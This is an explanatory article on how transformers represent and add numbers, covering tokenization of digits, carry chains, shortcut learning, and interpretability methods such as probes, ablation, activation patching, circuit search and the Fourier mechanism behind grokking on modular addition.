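# Place value in transformers, and whether neural networks learn algorithms or shortcuts

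## What is place value, and what does a transformer see when it reads a number?

Place value is the convention that a digit's value depends on its position in a numeral. In 478, the 4 means four hundreds, the 7 means seven tens and the 8 means eight units. Roman numerals mostly lack this convention. A C generally adds a hundred wherever it appears, and 228 takes eight symbols, CCXXVIII. In a place-value system, each position represents a power of a fixed number, the base. The everyday base is ten, so ten symbols are enough to write any whole number.

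The convention also makes addition easy. A child who knows the sums of single digits and when to carry can add numbers of any length. A neural network starts without that rule. It is a program controlled by many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them on examples until the outputs are right. The trained parameters might implement the carrying rule, another exact method, or a collection of partial regularities that fails on unusual numbers. Addition is a convenient way to find out which. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) uses it because anyone can compute the correct answer and the hard cases are known in advance.

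### Column addition

Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025), in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, write the school method as two formulas. Number the columns from the right, starting at 1. Let $x_j$ and $y_j$ be the two digits in column $j$, $c_j$ the carry that arrives there, and $b$ the base. The answer's digit in that column, and the carry that goes to the next one, are

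$$s_j = (x_j + y_j + c_j) \bmod b$$

$$c_{j+1} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ x_j + y_j + c_j \ge b, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

where "mod $b$" means the remainder after division by $b$. Nothing arrives in the units column, so $c_1 = 0$. The carry never exceeds 1, since even 9 + 9 + 1 is only 19.

To add 478 and 356, we start with the units. 8 + 6 = 14, so we write 4 and carry 1. In the tens, 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. In the hundreds, 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 834. The rules for finding each digit and carry don't depend on how long the numbers are. In base 10, the method has 200 cases (100 pairs of digits, each with or without an incoming carry), applied to each column from right to left.

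In 555 + 448, the units sum to 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. The tens digits sum to only 9, which would not produce a carry, but the carried 1 makes 10, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. The same happens in the hundreds, so the carry that began in the units passes through every other column, and the answer is 1003. If we replace 448 with 444, the sum is 999, so changing only the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer and its length.

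Quirke and colleagues sort columns by the sum of their digits. A column that sums to 10 or more always sends a carry onward, one that sums to 8 or less never does, and one that sums to 9 does so only if it receives a carry. The carry into any column therefore depends on the nearest column to its right that does *not* sum to 9. If that column sums to 10 or more, a carry arrives, and otherwise none does.

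### How rare long carry chains are

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 sum to 10 or more, 10 sum to 9, and 45 sum to 8 or less. So if the digits are random and a carry arrives in a column with probability $p$, the next column receives one with probability $0.45 + 0.10\,p$. No carry enters the units column, so the probabilities for the columns after it are 0.45, 0.495, 0.4995 and so on, and they approach one half. Diaconis and Fulman (2008), in *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix*, show that in base $b$ the chance of a carry out of column $j$, counting from the units, is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - 1/b^j)$, so the limit is one half in every base.

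Carries are therefore common, but long carry chains, in which one carry travels through a run of columns that each sum to 9, are rare. The chance that $k$ given neighbouring columns all sum to 9 is $10^{-k}$, and a carry must also arrive at the right-hand end of the run, which roughly halves the probability. The pattern of 555 + 448 needs a units column that produces a carry and two columns that pass it on, which has probability 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about one in 222. For ten-digit numbers, a carry that starts in the units and crosses all nine remaining columns occurs about once in two billion random sums.

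Longer numbers have more places for a carry chain to begin, but the average carry propagation length grows slowly with the number of digits. *The carry propagation of the successor function* (2019) gives this average as about $\log_2 n$ when adding two random binary numbers of $n$ digits. Half of all binary columns pass a carry on, compared with one in ten decimal columns. Similar reasoning gives roughly $\log_{10} n$ for decimal, or about two columns for numbers of a hundred digits.

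Quirke and colleagues faced this problem when they trained small networks. Their class of deepest chains made up about 3 in 10,000 random ten-digit questions, which by the arithmetic above is about how often a carry travels through four columns or more. They changed 60% of the training data to include more rare cases, for instance by altering digits so that chosen columns summed to 9.

Test data have the same problem. A program that worked out each carry from the three columns to the right, and assumed that no carry came from further away, would answer about 99.7% of random ten-digit sums correctly. It would get 5555555555 + 4444444448 wrong. Random test sets contain many short carries but very few long ones, so a high score doesn't show that a program can handle long carries.

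### What a transformer computes

The transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, works on tokens. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into these units, each of which may be a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a group of digits. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *TokSuite* that each token has an identification number in a fixed vocabulary, which the model uses to look up a vector, a long list of numbers set during training. The identification number of the token "7" is unrelated to the value seven. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) point out in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* that any difference between 153 and 154 inside the model therefore has to come from how the two tokens occur in training text.

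In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the rest of the model's processing as a running sum. Each position in the text has its own sum, called a residual stream, which starts as the token's vector. Each layer computes something from these streams and adds the result back in, so later layers can use it.

Each layer has two parts, attention heads and an MLP. The attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head computes how well that position and each earlier one match what it is tuned to detect, turns the matches into weights, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream at the current position. The head computes which positions to copy from separately from what to copy. The MLP transforms each position's vector independently, using many simple units called neurons. It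 could, for example, turn two digits that a head has brought together into their sum. After the last layer, a final step called unembedding converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the model's prediction of the next token.

A transformer needs attention to add numbers. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, and so no attention, which can predict the next token only from the current one. Given "478+356=", it would have to predict what comes next from the equals sign alone.

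Heads also need some way to tell positions apart, because basic attention compares contents and ignores order. A common solution, rotary embedding, rotates the vectors that a head compares by an angle that grows with position, so that the match reflects the distance between two tokens. Trinity Large, an open model by the company Arcee AI, uses rotary embeddings in three layers out of four, and those layers attend only to nearby tokens. The fourth attends to the whole text and uses no position information (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*). To add 478+356, a head has to pair the 7 with the 5 and not with the 6. With one token per digit, the 7 and the 5 are four tokens apart. In a sum of two four-digit numbers, matching digits are five tokens apart, so a head that has learned a fixed distance will pair the wrong digits.

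Training repeatedly has the model predict the next token, then adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. A language model trains on trillions of tokens of text, of which arithmetic is a small part, while the networks of Quirke and colleagues trained only on arithmetic questions and answers. Those networks are also much smaller, with two or three layers and about ten million parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers, and Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters.

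### Writing the answer from the left

To answer a question, a transformer produces one token, appends it to the text, and runs again to produce the next. Numbers in ordinary text begin with the digit that has the highest place value, so the model must produce that digit first, even though column addition produces it last.

In most sums, the leading digit of the answer depends only on the leading column and perhaps its neighbour. In 555 + 448 = 1003, it depends on every column. The first digit is 1 because the units sum to 13; if they summed to 9, it would be 9. A person adding on paper can work through the columns one at a time, taking as many steps as the number requires, but a transformer that writes the leading digit first has to work out all the carries before it writes anything, within a fixed number of layers. Some researchers avoid this problem by training on answers written with the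 units digit first.

The task is awkward but possible, because the entire question appears before the answer begins, and a transformer can find the nearest column that does not sum to 9 without working through the columns from right to left. Small transformers can learn to resolve carry chains, given suitable training data.

Reading from left to right also causes a smaller problem because, as Dutulescu and colleagues note, an ordinary numeral does not state its length in advance. When the model reaches the 4 in 478, the number could still be four, forty-something or four million-something. The residual stream at that position can never contain the digit's place, because attention draws only on the text so far, so later positions have to supply it. One remedy they describe is to write the number of digits before each numeral.

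### How tokenizers cut up numbers

So far we have assumed that each digit is a token. This is true only for some models, and the difference changes the task. Early tokenizers split numbers according to the statistics of their training text. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that GPT-3's vocabulary had tokens for only some three-digit numbers, with no clear pattern. Newer tokenizers follow a fixed rule, but developers have not agreed on one.

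| Rule | Tokens of 1234567 | What the tokens are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 · 6 · 7 | each digit times its power of ten |
| Threes, from the left | 123 · 456 · 7 | 123 × 10,000 + 456 × 10 + 7 |
| Threes, from the right | 1 · 234 · 567 | 1 × 1,000,000 + 234 × 1,000 + 567 |

Splitting a number into single-digit tokens gives the model the base-10 numeral that people use. According to Dutulescu and colleagues, Google's PaLM, Meta's early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models do this. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, chose single digits for the Japanese model family LLM-jp-4 after their own trials showed better mathematical performance. With single digits, a forty-digit number takes forty tokens, whereas groups of three need only fourteen.

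With groups of three, the vocabulary has a token for every string of one, two or three digits. The numbers 478 and 356 are then single tokens, so their sum has one column, and the individual digits are available to the model only if training has encoded them in the tokens' vectors. A longer number is in effect written in base 1000. The formulas for column addition still hold with $b = 1000$, but there are now a million pairs of "digits" instead of a hundred. Carry chains between tokens become even rarer, because a column passes on an incoming carry only when its two tokens sum to 999, which happens one time in a thousand.

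This description is exact only for numbers split into tokens from the right. When a number is split from the left, a token's value depends on how many digits follow it, so 123 is worth 1,230,000 in 1234567 and 12,300,000 in 12345678. *IGC* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B splits numbers from the left and argued that this makes a digit's place much harder to learn, because the place depends on the length of the whole number.

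The scheme is nonetheless widespread. According to *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), recent OpenAI tokenizers use a default pattern that takes runs of one to three digits. Anthropic's models appear to do the same. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports Anthropic's token counts from September 2026 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 as a number was lengthened one digit at a time. The count rose at the first digit and at every third digit after it, up to the fortieth. This fits groups of three from the left, though counts alone cannot prove where the cuts fall. Trinity Large is an exception. Sirovatka and colleagues cut from the right so that every token has a fixed place value, and they cite Singh and Strouse as the reason.

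Singh and Strouse tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers. Both models split numbers into tokens from the left, but commas, as in 8,302,080, force a split from the right. Adding commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. A separator such as # worked about as well, so familiarity with commas does not explain the gain. The extra tokens don't explain it either, because separators that kept the split from the left brought no such improvement.

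Most of the drop in accuracy came from sums whose answer is longer than either number, so that the answer's tokens don't line up with the question's. GPT-3.5 got about 8% of these right. In nearly all its wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference. Whichever way the digits were split into tokens, almost all the remaining errors were off by one, usually in the last digit of an answer token, where a carry from the next token would be added.

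These are old models, and Singh and Strouse found that the gap was narrower in larger ones, so we can infer little about current systems from the percentages. Singh and Strouse took the regular pattern of errors as a strong hint that the models use some underlying algorithm rather than loosely matching similar sums in the training text. But a shortcut that always fails on the same kind of input would also produce regular errors.

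## What would show that a network runs an algorithm rather than a shortcut?

Regular errors and right answers are each consistent with more than one mechanism. For example, a network that completes 478 + 356 with 834 could be using any of four mechanisms.

A network that correctly adds numbers below 1,000 could have memorised a table of the sums, because the table has only a million entries and a large network could store them. For ten-digit numbers, the table would need about $10^{20}$ entries, far more than any network has parameters.

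A network could rely on a shortcut, a regularity that gives right answers on most inputs like those in training but fails on others. One example is the three-column program, which ignores any carry from further away.

A network could add two numbers by combining heuristics, which are simple rules that each narrow the answer without fixing it. If the numbers end in 8 and 6, the answer must end in 4, since 8 + 6 = 14. A rough sense of the two sizes might place the answer between 829 and 838. Together, these rules give 834, because any ten consecutive numbers include only one that ends in 4.

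An algorithm is a procedure that gives the right answer on every input in a stated range through defined intermediate steps. The school method is one algorithm for addition. Another finds each carry directly from the nearest column to the right whose digits don't sum to 9. Because the range is part of the definition, an eight-digit pocket calculator that adds exactly up to its limit is running an algorithm, even though it fails on nine-digit numbers.

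Intermediate steps can distinguish an algorithm from a shortcut when answers alone can't, since a complete table or a good enough set of heuristics is also right on every input in its range. In column addition, the carry into the hundreds of 478 + 356 should be 1, and changing it to 0 should turn 834 into 734. A collection of heuristics may contain no such quantity to change. Removing one heuristic would probably make many answers a little less reliable, without shifting any particular digit by a predictable amount.

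### Shortcut learning

The current use of the term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper gave one name to failures that researchers had studied under several names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. Its simplest example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes were moved elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned their locations.

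Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets. Some rules fit the training examples, some of those also work on new examples from the same source, and a few of those still work on examples that differ systematically from the training set. A shortcut works on new examples from the same source but fails on the systematically different ones. In the star and moon pictures, rules based on shape, location and the number of white pixels would each have passed any test from the same source, so a larger test of that kind would not have told them apart.

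A random sample of sums, which contains few long carry chains, is a test of this kind. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people decide which rule counts as the intended one. Addition differs from picture recognition in that everyone agrees on the intended answers, but several exact methods produce them. A network that does not carry as schoolchildren do may therefore still have an algorithm.

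### Finitely many sums never fix the rule

Even a test with unusual sums covers only finitely many of them. The philosopher Saul Kripke built a puzzle on this in 1982, in a book about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives as

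$$x \oplus y = x + y \ \text{ if } \ x, y < 57, \ \text{ otherwise } 5$$

so you should have answered 5. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild, but every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as plus, and he asks which fact about you rules quus out. You might appeal to a more basic rule, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together. The sceptic can reinterpret your past counting in the same way. You might appeal to how you would answer in future. But you can answer only finitely many sums in a lifetime, and the sceptic can move the threshold beyond all of them.

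In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the puzzle to language models, with the training data in place of your past sums. They conclude that high accuracy on unseen questions, or on a few selected kinds of unusual question, isn't enough to show that a model has acquired a rule. The worry is more practical for networks than for people, because functions like quus, such as the three-column program, are easy to build.

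Mistakes are ambiguous in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes someone who regularly answers 19 + 19 with 28. We could describe this person as adding but forgetting to carry, or as correctly computing a function without carrying.

Looking inside a network resolves part of the problem. Anyone who reads the code of the three-column program will find its limit without having to find the rare sum it gets wrong. The philosopher David Lewis replied to Kripke that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding means doing something different. Philosophers dispute whether that settles what a person means, but in a network we can look for a separate mechanism that takes over once the numbers reach some size.

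Inspection can't show that a network adds numbers of every size, because no physical mechanism does. A transformer can accept inputs only up to a certain length, its internal numbers have limited precision, and its hardware sometimes fails. To describe what it would do with unlimited memory and no faults, we would already have to know which procedure it runs and which outputs count as faults. We can check whether, for a stated range of inputs, the steps of a proposed procedure occur inside the network and produce the network's answers.

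### What each test can exclude

Researchers use seven kinds of test. The first three are based only on the network's answers, and the other four are based on its internal workings. Within each group, the later tests generally rule out more shortcuts.

| Test | What a good result excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out questions | a memorised table | shortcuts that work on typical inputs |
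| Accuracy on selected hard cases | shortcuts that fail on those cases | all other shortcuts |
| Accuracy on longer numbers | methods that work only at the trained lengths | methods that fail at still greater lengths |
| Linear probe | very little about the method | whether the network uses the quantity |
| Ablation | the possibility that the removed part was idle | what the part contributed |
| Activation patching | explanations that predict a different effect on the answer | other routes, and what happens later |
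| Keeping only a proposed circuit | the possibility that the task needs the rest of the network | other circuits that would do as well |

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, took one small transformer through most of these tests. The question in their task has three parts: a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, counted from 0 at the right. The network must report the digit that stands at position $D$ when $N$ is written in base $B$. The answer is

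$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Take $N = 255$ and $B = 16$. Since 255 = 15 × 16 + 15, the digit at position 0 is 15 and so is the digit at position 1. At position 2 the number has no digit, and the network should answer 00.

The formula also suggests an algorithm. For position 1, we compute $16^1 = 16$, divide 255 by 16 to get 15.94, round down to 15, and take the remainder after division by 16, which is again 15. The researchers could therefore specify in advance which intermediate quantities to look for, which is rarely possible with ordinary language.

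### Testing the answers

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers from scratch, each from a different random starting point, or seed, on values of $N$ from 0 to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. They held back certain combinations of number and base for testing. A network might have been trained on 255 in other bases and on other numbers in base 16, but not on 255 in base 16. Average accuracy on the held-back combinations was 99.83%, and two of the three networks made no mistakes.

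This rules out a table of memorised questions, but not reliance on neighbouring numbers. For any held-back combination, about nine in ten of the other values of $N$ appeared in training with the same base. A network that had seen 254 in base 16 could get the digit of 255 at position 1 right by copying that of 254, since both are 15. Copying fails at position 0, where the digit changes from one number to the next, though the change is very regular.

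The study does not test the networks on longer numbers. A question and its answer fill exactly 13 tokens, the most that these networks accept, and only three of them are for the digits of $N$. But the whole range contains only 29,000 combinations of number and base, few enough to check every one. If a network answered them all correctly, that would rule out a shortcut in the sense used here, but the network could still be using a complete table, a sufficient set of heuristics or an algorithm.

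For addition, researchers can learn more from answers alone, because they can test carry chains of each length separately. A network that gets long chains right does not use the three-column shortcut, though it may use another that nobody has thought to test.

Testing a model on numbers longer than those it trained on tests for many shortcuts at once. Barman and colleagues found that their addition models were almost perfect at the lengths in the training data, but that accuracy collapsed beyond them. Six remedies from earlier research often changed the length at which this happened, sometimes by a lot, but none prevented it. Barman and colleagues conclude that the models failed to learn the rule. That is fair if the rule has to cover numbers of every length, but the collapse doesn't show that the models used a shortcut at the lengths they trained on, so success on longer numbers is more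 informative than failure. For instance, an attention head that has learned a fixed distance between matching digits could take part in an exact method at one length and fail at the next.

Another test is to ask a language model to show its working. Barman and colleagues gave models an explicit addition rule to apply one column at a time, and asked for every intermediate state as well as the sum. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but all the written steps were correct in only 24 of those 90. In the other 66, the model must have reached the right answer in some other way or recovered from its mistakes.

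### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. Alain and Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A researcher runs many inputs through a finished network, records the vector $h$ at one position and layer each time, and fits a prediction of the form

$$\hat{y} = W h + b$$

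to the quantity of interest, for example the carry into the hundreds. If the prediction is accurate on inputs that played no part in the fitting, the quantity is "linearly decodable" from that place in the network. To predict a category instead of a number, one more function turns the result into a choice.

A probe should be a simple formula because a powerful enough probe could learn to add. The question "478+356=" already contains everything that determines the answer, so such a probe could find sums in a network that had never computed any. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cites this worry about complex probes, which may infer features that the network doesn't use.

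A linear probe can do some arithmetic itself, so detecting a carry with one doesn't show that the network computed it. Suppose that the vector at some position holds copies of the last two digits of 478 and of 356, each in a form that a linear formula can read. A linear classifier can calculate 10 × (7 + 5) + (8 + 6) = 134 and detect a carry into the hundreds because the result is at least 100. It would do this perfectly even if the network had only copied the four digits there. A failed probe is also inconclusive. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the information may be present in a form that a linear formula can't extract.

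Darade and Thorat probed for each quantity in their formula and measured success by R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the probe accounts for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. At the token that gives $D$, which comes after the number and the base in the question, the probe could decode $B^D$ almost perfectly after the first layer. The quotient $N/B^D$ reached an R² of 0.96 two layers later, with or without rounding down. The final answer was most decodable near the end of the network, at one of the positions that produce the answer, with an R² of 0.94. The quantities appeared in roughly the order of the formula. On its own, this order would suggest that the network computes them in turn.

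Two controls complicate that conclusion. A linear formula given the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ predicts the quotient with an R² of only 0.50, so the network's vectors do make the quotient easier to read. But when Darade and Thorat ran the same probes on untrained networks, whose parameters were still random, the quotient was already substantially decodable. At the position of $D$, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one. A random network still combines its inputs in many different ways across a vector of 384 numbers, and a linear probe can often find a combination of those numbers that follows the target. Probes also succeed on untrained encoders in tasks based on the Collatz sequence. In language models, the vectors for numbers can have clearly periodic spectra but lack structure that a simple readout can use.

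Training shaped some quantities much more than others. It closed 89% of the gap for the final answer at the output position where that answer was clearest. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one gives better evidence of what was learned than R² alone, but it still doesn't show what the network uses.

The same problem arises in the study of brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that information can also be left over from earlier processing, and that nothing later in the network uses it.

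Finding out what a network uses requires intervening on its internal activity, because a probe can rely on features that the network does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) demonstrates this directly. It breaks a model's activity into many separate features and distinguishes those that only a probe relies on from those that both the probe and the model use. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour, whereas removing the shared features changed the model's output far more often.

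### Ablation

Ablation means removing or averaging out a component to see what the network can no longer do. The two positions that produce the answer's two digits normally attend to the token that gives $D$. Darade and Thorat ablated this attention by blocking it in some layers, and left everything else unchanged.

With the layers numbered from 0, blocking layer 0 had no effect. Blocking layers 0 and 1 reduced accuracy from 99.83% to 73%, and blocking all ten reduced it to 32%, some of which could come from lucky guesses. Blocking layers 4 to 9 made almost no difference, and accuracy was still 91% with layers 2 to 9 blocked. Blocking layer 1 as well reduced it to 35%.

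The network is therefore most sensitive to blocking at layer 1. Attention in that layer copies what layer 0 left at the position of $D$, before the quotient becomes most decodable there. If the answer depended on the later, clearer version of the quotient, blocking the later layers should have done more damage. But the quotient is already fairly decodable after layer 0, so layer 1 might be copying it. The ablation doesn't identify what information is copied.

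Ablation also has a general weakness. Removing part of a network puts the rest in a state that never occurred in training, and the network may fail for that reason alone.

### Activation patching

Activation patching keeps the whole network intact but replaces some of its activations on one input with the corresponding activations from another input, called the donor. A hypothesis about what information those activations carry predicts how the network's answer should change.

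Suppose we run the network on the question with $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, where the right answer is 15. We also run it on a donor question that differs only in the number, say $N = 100$, where the quotient rounds down to 6 and the answer is 06. We then rerun the original question, but whenever the output positions read from the position of $D$, we substitute what they would read there in the donor run. If that route carries the quotient, the network now receives 6 instead of 15, and its answer should move towards 06. If the route carries only the request for position 1, the answer should not change, because both questions request position 1.

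Darade and Thorat did this for three kinds of donor. In every layer, they replaced everything the output positions read from the position of $D$. They used only questions the networks had answered correctly.

| The donor differs in | Original answer kept | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| the number $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| the base $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| the digit position $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The quotient depends on all three inputs, so a route that carried it would have produced changes in all three rows. This route carries the requested digit position and nothing else that affects the answer. The quotient can be decoded at the position of $D$, but the output positions do not get it from there.

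When the researchers patched layer 1 alone, the three networks gave the donor's answer 68% of the time, with a range of 43% to 81% across networks, and the original answer 25% of the time. So layer 1 has a large influence, but the request for a digit position also travels through other layers.

The result is unusually clear for two reasons. The experiment has a built-in control, because patching this route from a donor with a different $D$ changes the answer almost every time. The researchers also replaced everything that the output positions read from the position of $D$, so they didn't have to guess which part held the quotient.

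The result also covers only one route. The output positions can attend directly to the tokens for $N$ and $B$, so they might compute the quotient themselves rather than receive it from elsewhere.

### Keeping only a proposed circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that can produce most of the network's behaviour on a task on its own. To test a proposed circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it and measure what the network can still do. Darade and Thorat worked backwards from the output positions, keeping each attention route whose removal lowered accuracy enough. These circuits kept 28% of the possible connections between positions and still answered 93.4% of held-out questions correctly.

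In these circuits, $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the output positions along mostly separate routes and come together there late. Of the 18 connections that appeared in any of the three circuits, 17 appeared in all of them. The search found little sign that the network combines the three inputs into a quotient before the output positions. This extends the patching result beyond the one route, but the evidence is weaker because the smaller circuits lose about six points of accuracy.

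Agreement between the three networks shows that the finding doesn't depend on one random starting point, but not that the circuit is the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether circuits are unique, using a network small enough to search completely, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. This is the digit you write down when adding two binary digits, ignoring the carry. They found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each could be read as a working arrangement of logic gates in about 536 ways.

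They also tried the reverse procedure, starting with two candidate ways to build XOR from simpler gates and looking for each in the network. By the usual causal standard, they found both, in 159 places altogether. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small random noise Méloux and colleagues added, so few cases can expose a wrong explanation. When they trained one network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Arithmetic on larger numbers should rule out more explanations, since each proposed step has to be right in thousands or millions of cases. But a ten-layer transformer is too large to search exhaustively, so nobody can check how many explanations remain.

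### The computation that the tests did not recover

Darade and Thorat traced what information reaches the output positions of the base-digit networks, but how the networks combine it there is still an open question. The networks might divide, round down and take a remainder in the order the formula suggests, but later and in a different place than the probes suggested. They might instead use another exact method, or a set of heuristics that is sufficient for numbers below 1,000. The experiments rule out one specific account, in which the network computes the quotient at the position of $D$ and sends it on.

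To go further, a researcher could write down a candidate algorithm as a set of variables (here $B^D$, the quotient and the answer) and look for each variable in the vectors at the output positions. A computer usually has to learn how to translate the vectors into variables. The researcher then replaces a variable's value in one question with its value from another, in both the algorithm and the network, and checks whether the algorithm and the network still give the same answer.

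In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that this test is uninformative if the translation may be any reversible function, because under fairly weak assumptions some such translation matches any network to any algorithm. The main assumption is that different inputs produce different internal vectors, so a sufficiently complicated translation can identify the input from its vector and carry out the algorithm itself. In one experiment, the task was to finish a sentence with the right one of two names. Language models with random parameters could not do this at all, yet they still obtained perfect matches on those models.

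Researchers usually require the translation to be linear, which avoids this form of the problem. But that restriction assumes that networks store quantities linearly, and some apparently do not. A match is more convincing when the researchers decide beforehand which translations to allow and the same procedure fails on an untrained copy of the network.

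## How do trained networks add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock?

The most complete account of how a trained network does arithmetic comes from a simpler task than column addition. In modular addition, a sum starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. A meeting that starts at 10 o'clock and lasts three hours ends at 1, because the clock starts again at 12. For a modulus $n$, the task is to compute

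$$c = (a + b) \bmod n$$

where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers from 0 to $n - 1$. (Mathematicians put 0 where a clock face has 12.)

All the possible addition problems modulo $n$ fit in a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. For $n = 113$, the modulus in the best-known experiment, the table has 12,769 entries. Researchers train a network on some of the entries and test it on the rest. Each number is one token, and the tokens' vectors start out random, so nothing in the input shows that 57 comes after 56 or contains a 5. The network can learn about 57 only from the training entries in which it appears.

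### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers on tables of this kind and compared the task to solving a Sudoku. In their most dramatic example, division modulo 97, the network was trained on half of the table and fitted that half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It made very little progress on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and it needed nearly a million to get almost everything right. They used the term grokking for this pattern, in which a network generalizes to unseen examples long after it has fitted its training set.

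Power and colleagues found that the delay between learning the seen entries and the unseen ones shrinks as the network trains on more of the table. With weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at every training step, the network needed less than half as much data as with most other adjustments. On some tables, such as the one for $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the networks only memorised, even when trained on 95% of the entries. *Omnigrok* (2022) also reports grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, though the effect is weaker and the set-up slightly unusual. In networks that add multi-digit numbers, the delay also varies with the number base.

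During the delay, the network answers the training problems correctly because it has memorised the answers. Afterwards it reaches the same training accuracy in some other way.

### Numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out that other reason in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), for a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the table for 113. The network has four attention heads and 512 neurons. It reads the two numbers and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the equals sign. It fitted its training set early and generalized after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the data.

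The recovered method has three steps. First, the network turns each number into an angle,

$$a \mapsto w_k a, \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

and stores the angle as two values, its cosine and its sine. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The whole number $k$ is the frequency, the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 winds around the circle. At $k = 1$ the numbers sit in order around it, and at $k = 14$ each number sits 14 places further on than the one before.

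Second, the network combines the two points into the point for the sum. If $x_a$ is the cosine of the angle for $a$ and $y_a$ is its sine, and likewise for $b$, school trigonometry gives the cosine and sine for the sum:

$$x_{a+b} = x_a x_b - y_a y_b$$

$$y_{a+b} = y_a x_b + x_a y_b$$

Angles wrap around by themselves, so this step needs no rule for sums of 113 or more.

Third, the network scores each candidate answer $c$ by how close its point lies to the point for the sum, and adds up the scores over several frequencies:

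$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos w_k(a + b - c)$$

A cosine is at its largest, 1, when the angle is zero. That happens at every frequency when $c$ is the right answer.

On an ordinary clock face, for example, there is a single frequency and each hour is 30°, so adding 10 and 3 means adding the angles 300° and 90°. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.866 and 1. The first formula gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the second gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.866, 0.5) lies at 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The candidate answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 each score 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

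The second step multiplies values that depend on $a$ by values that depend on $b$, but most parts of a network only add. Attention can multiply because a head's output is a weight times the information it copies, and both can depend on the input. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads roughly perform this multiplication, each at one frequency. The other two mostly amplify the numbers' vectors.

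### Why one frequency is not enough

On the clock face, the right answer scores 0.134 higher than its neighbours. With 113 numbers on the circle, the points are much closer together, and at the lowest frequency the right answer scores only $1 - \cos(2\pi/113)$, or about 0.0015, higher than its neighbours. Very small errors in the network's internal numbers would therefore change the answer.

At a higher frequency, a different wrong answer scores almost as high as the right one. At $k = 14$, the next number up scores only 0.71. But the number eight above the right answer is 8 × 14 = 112 places around the circle, one short of a full turn, so it scores 0.998. Since 113 is prime, every frequency puts the same 113 points on the circle in a different order, and some wrong answer is always next to the right one.

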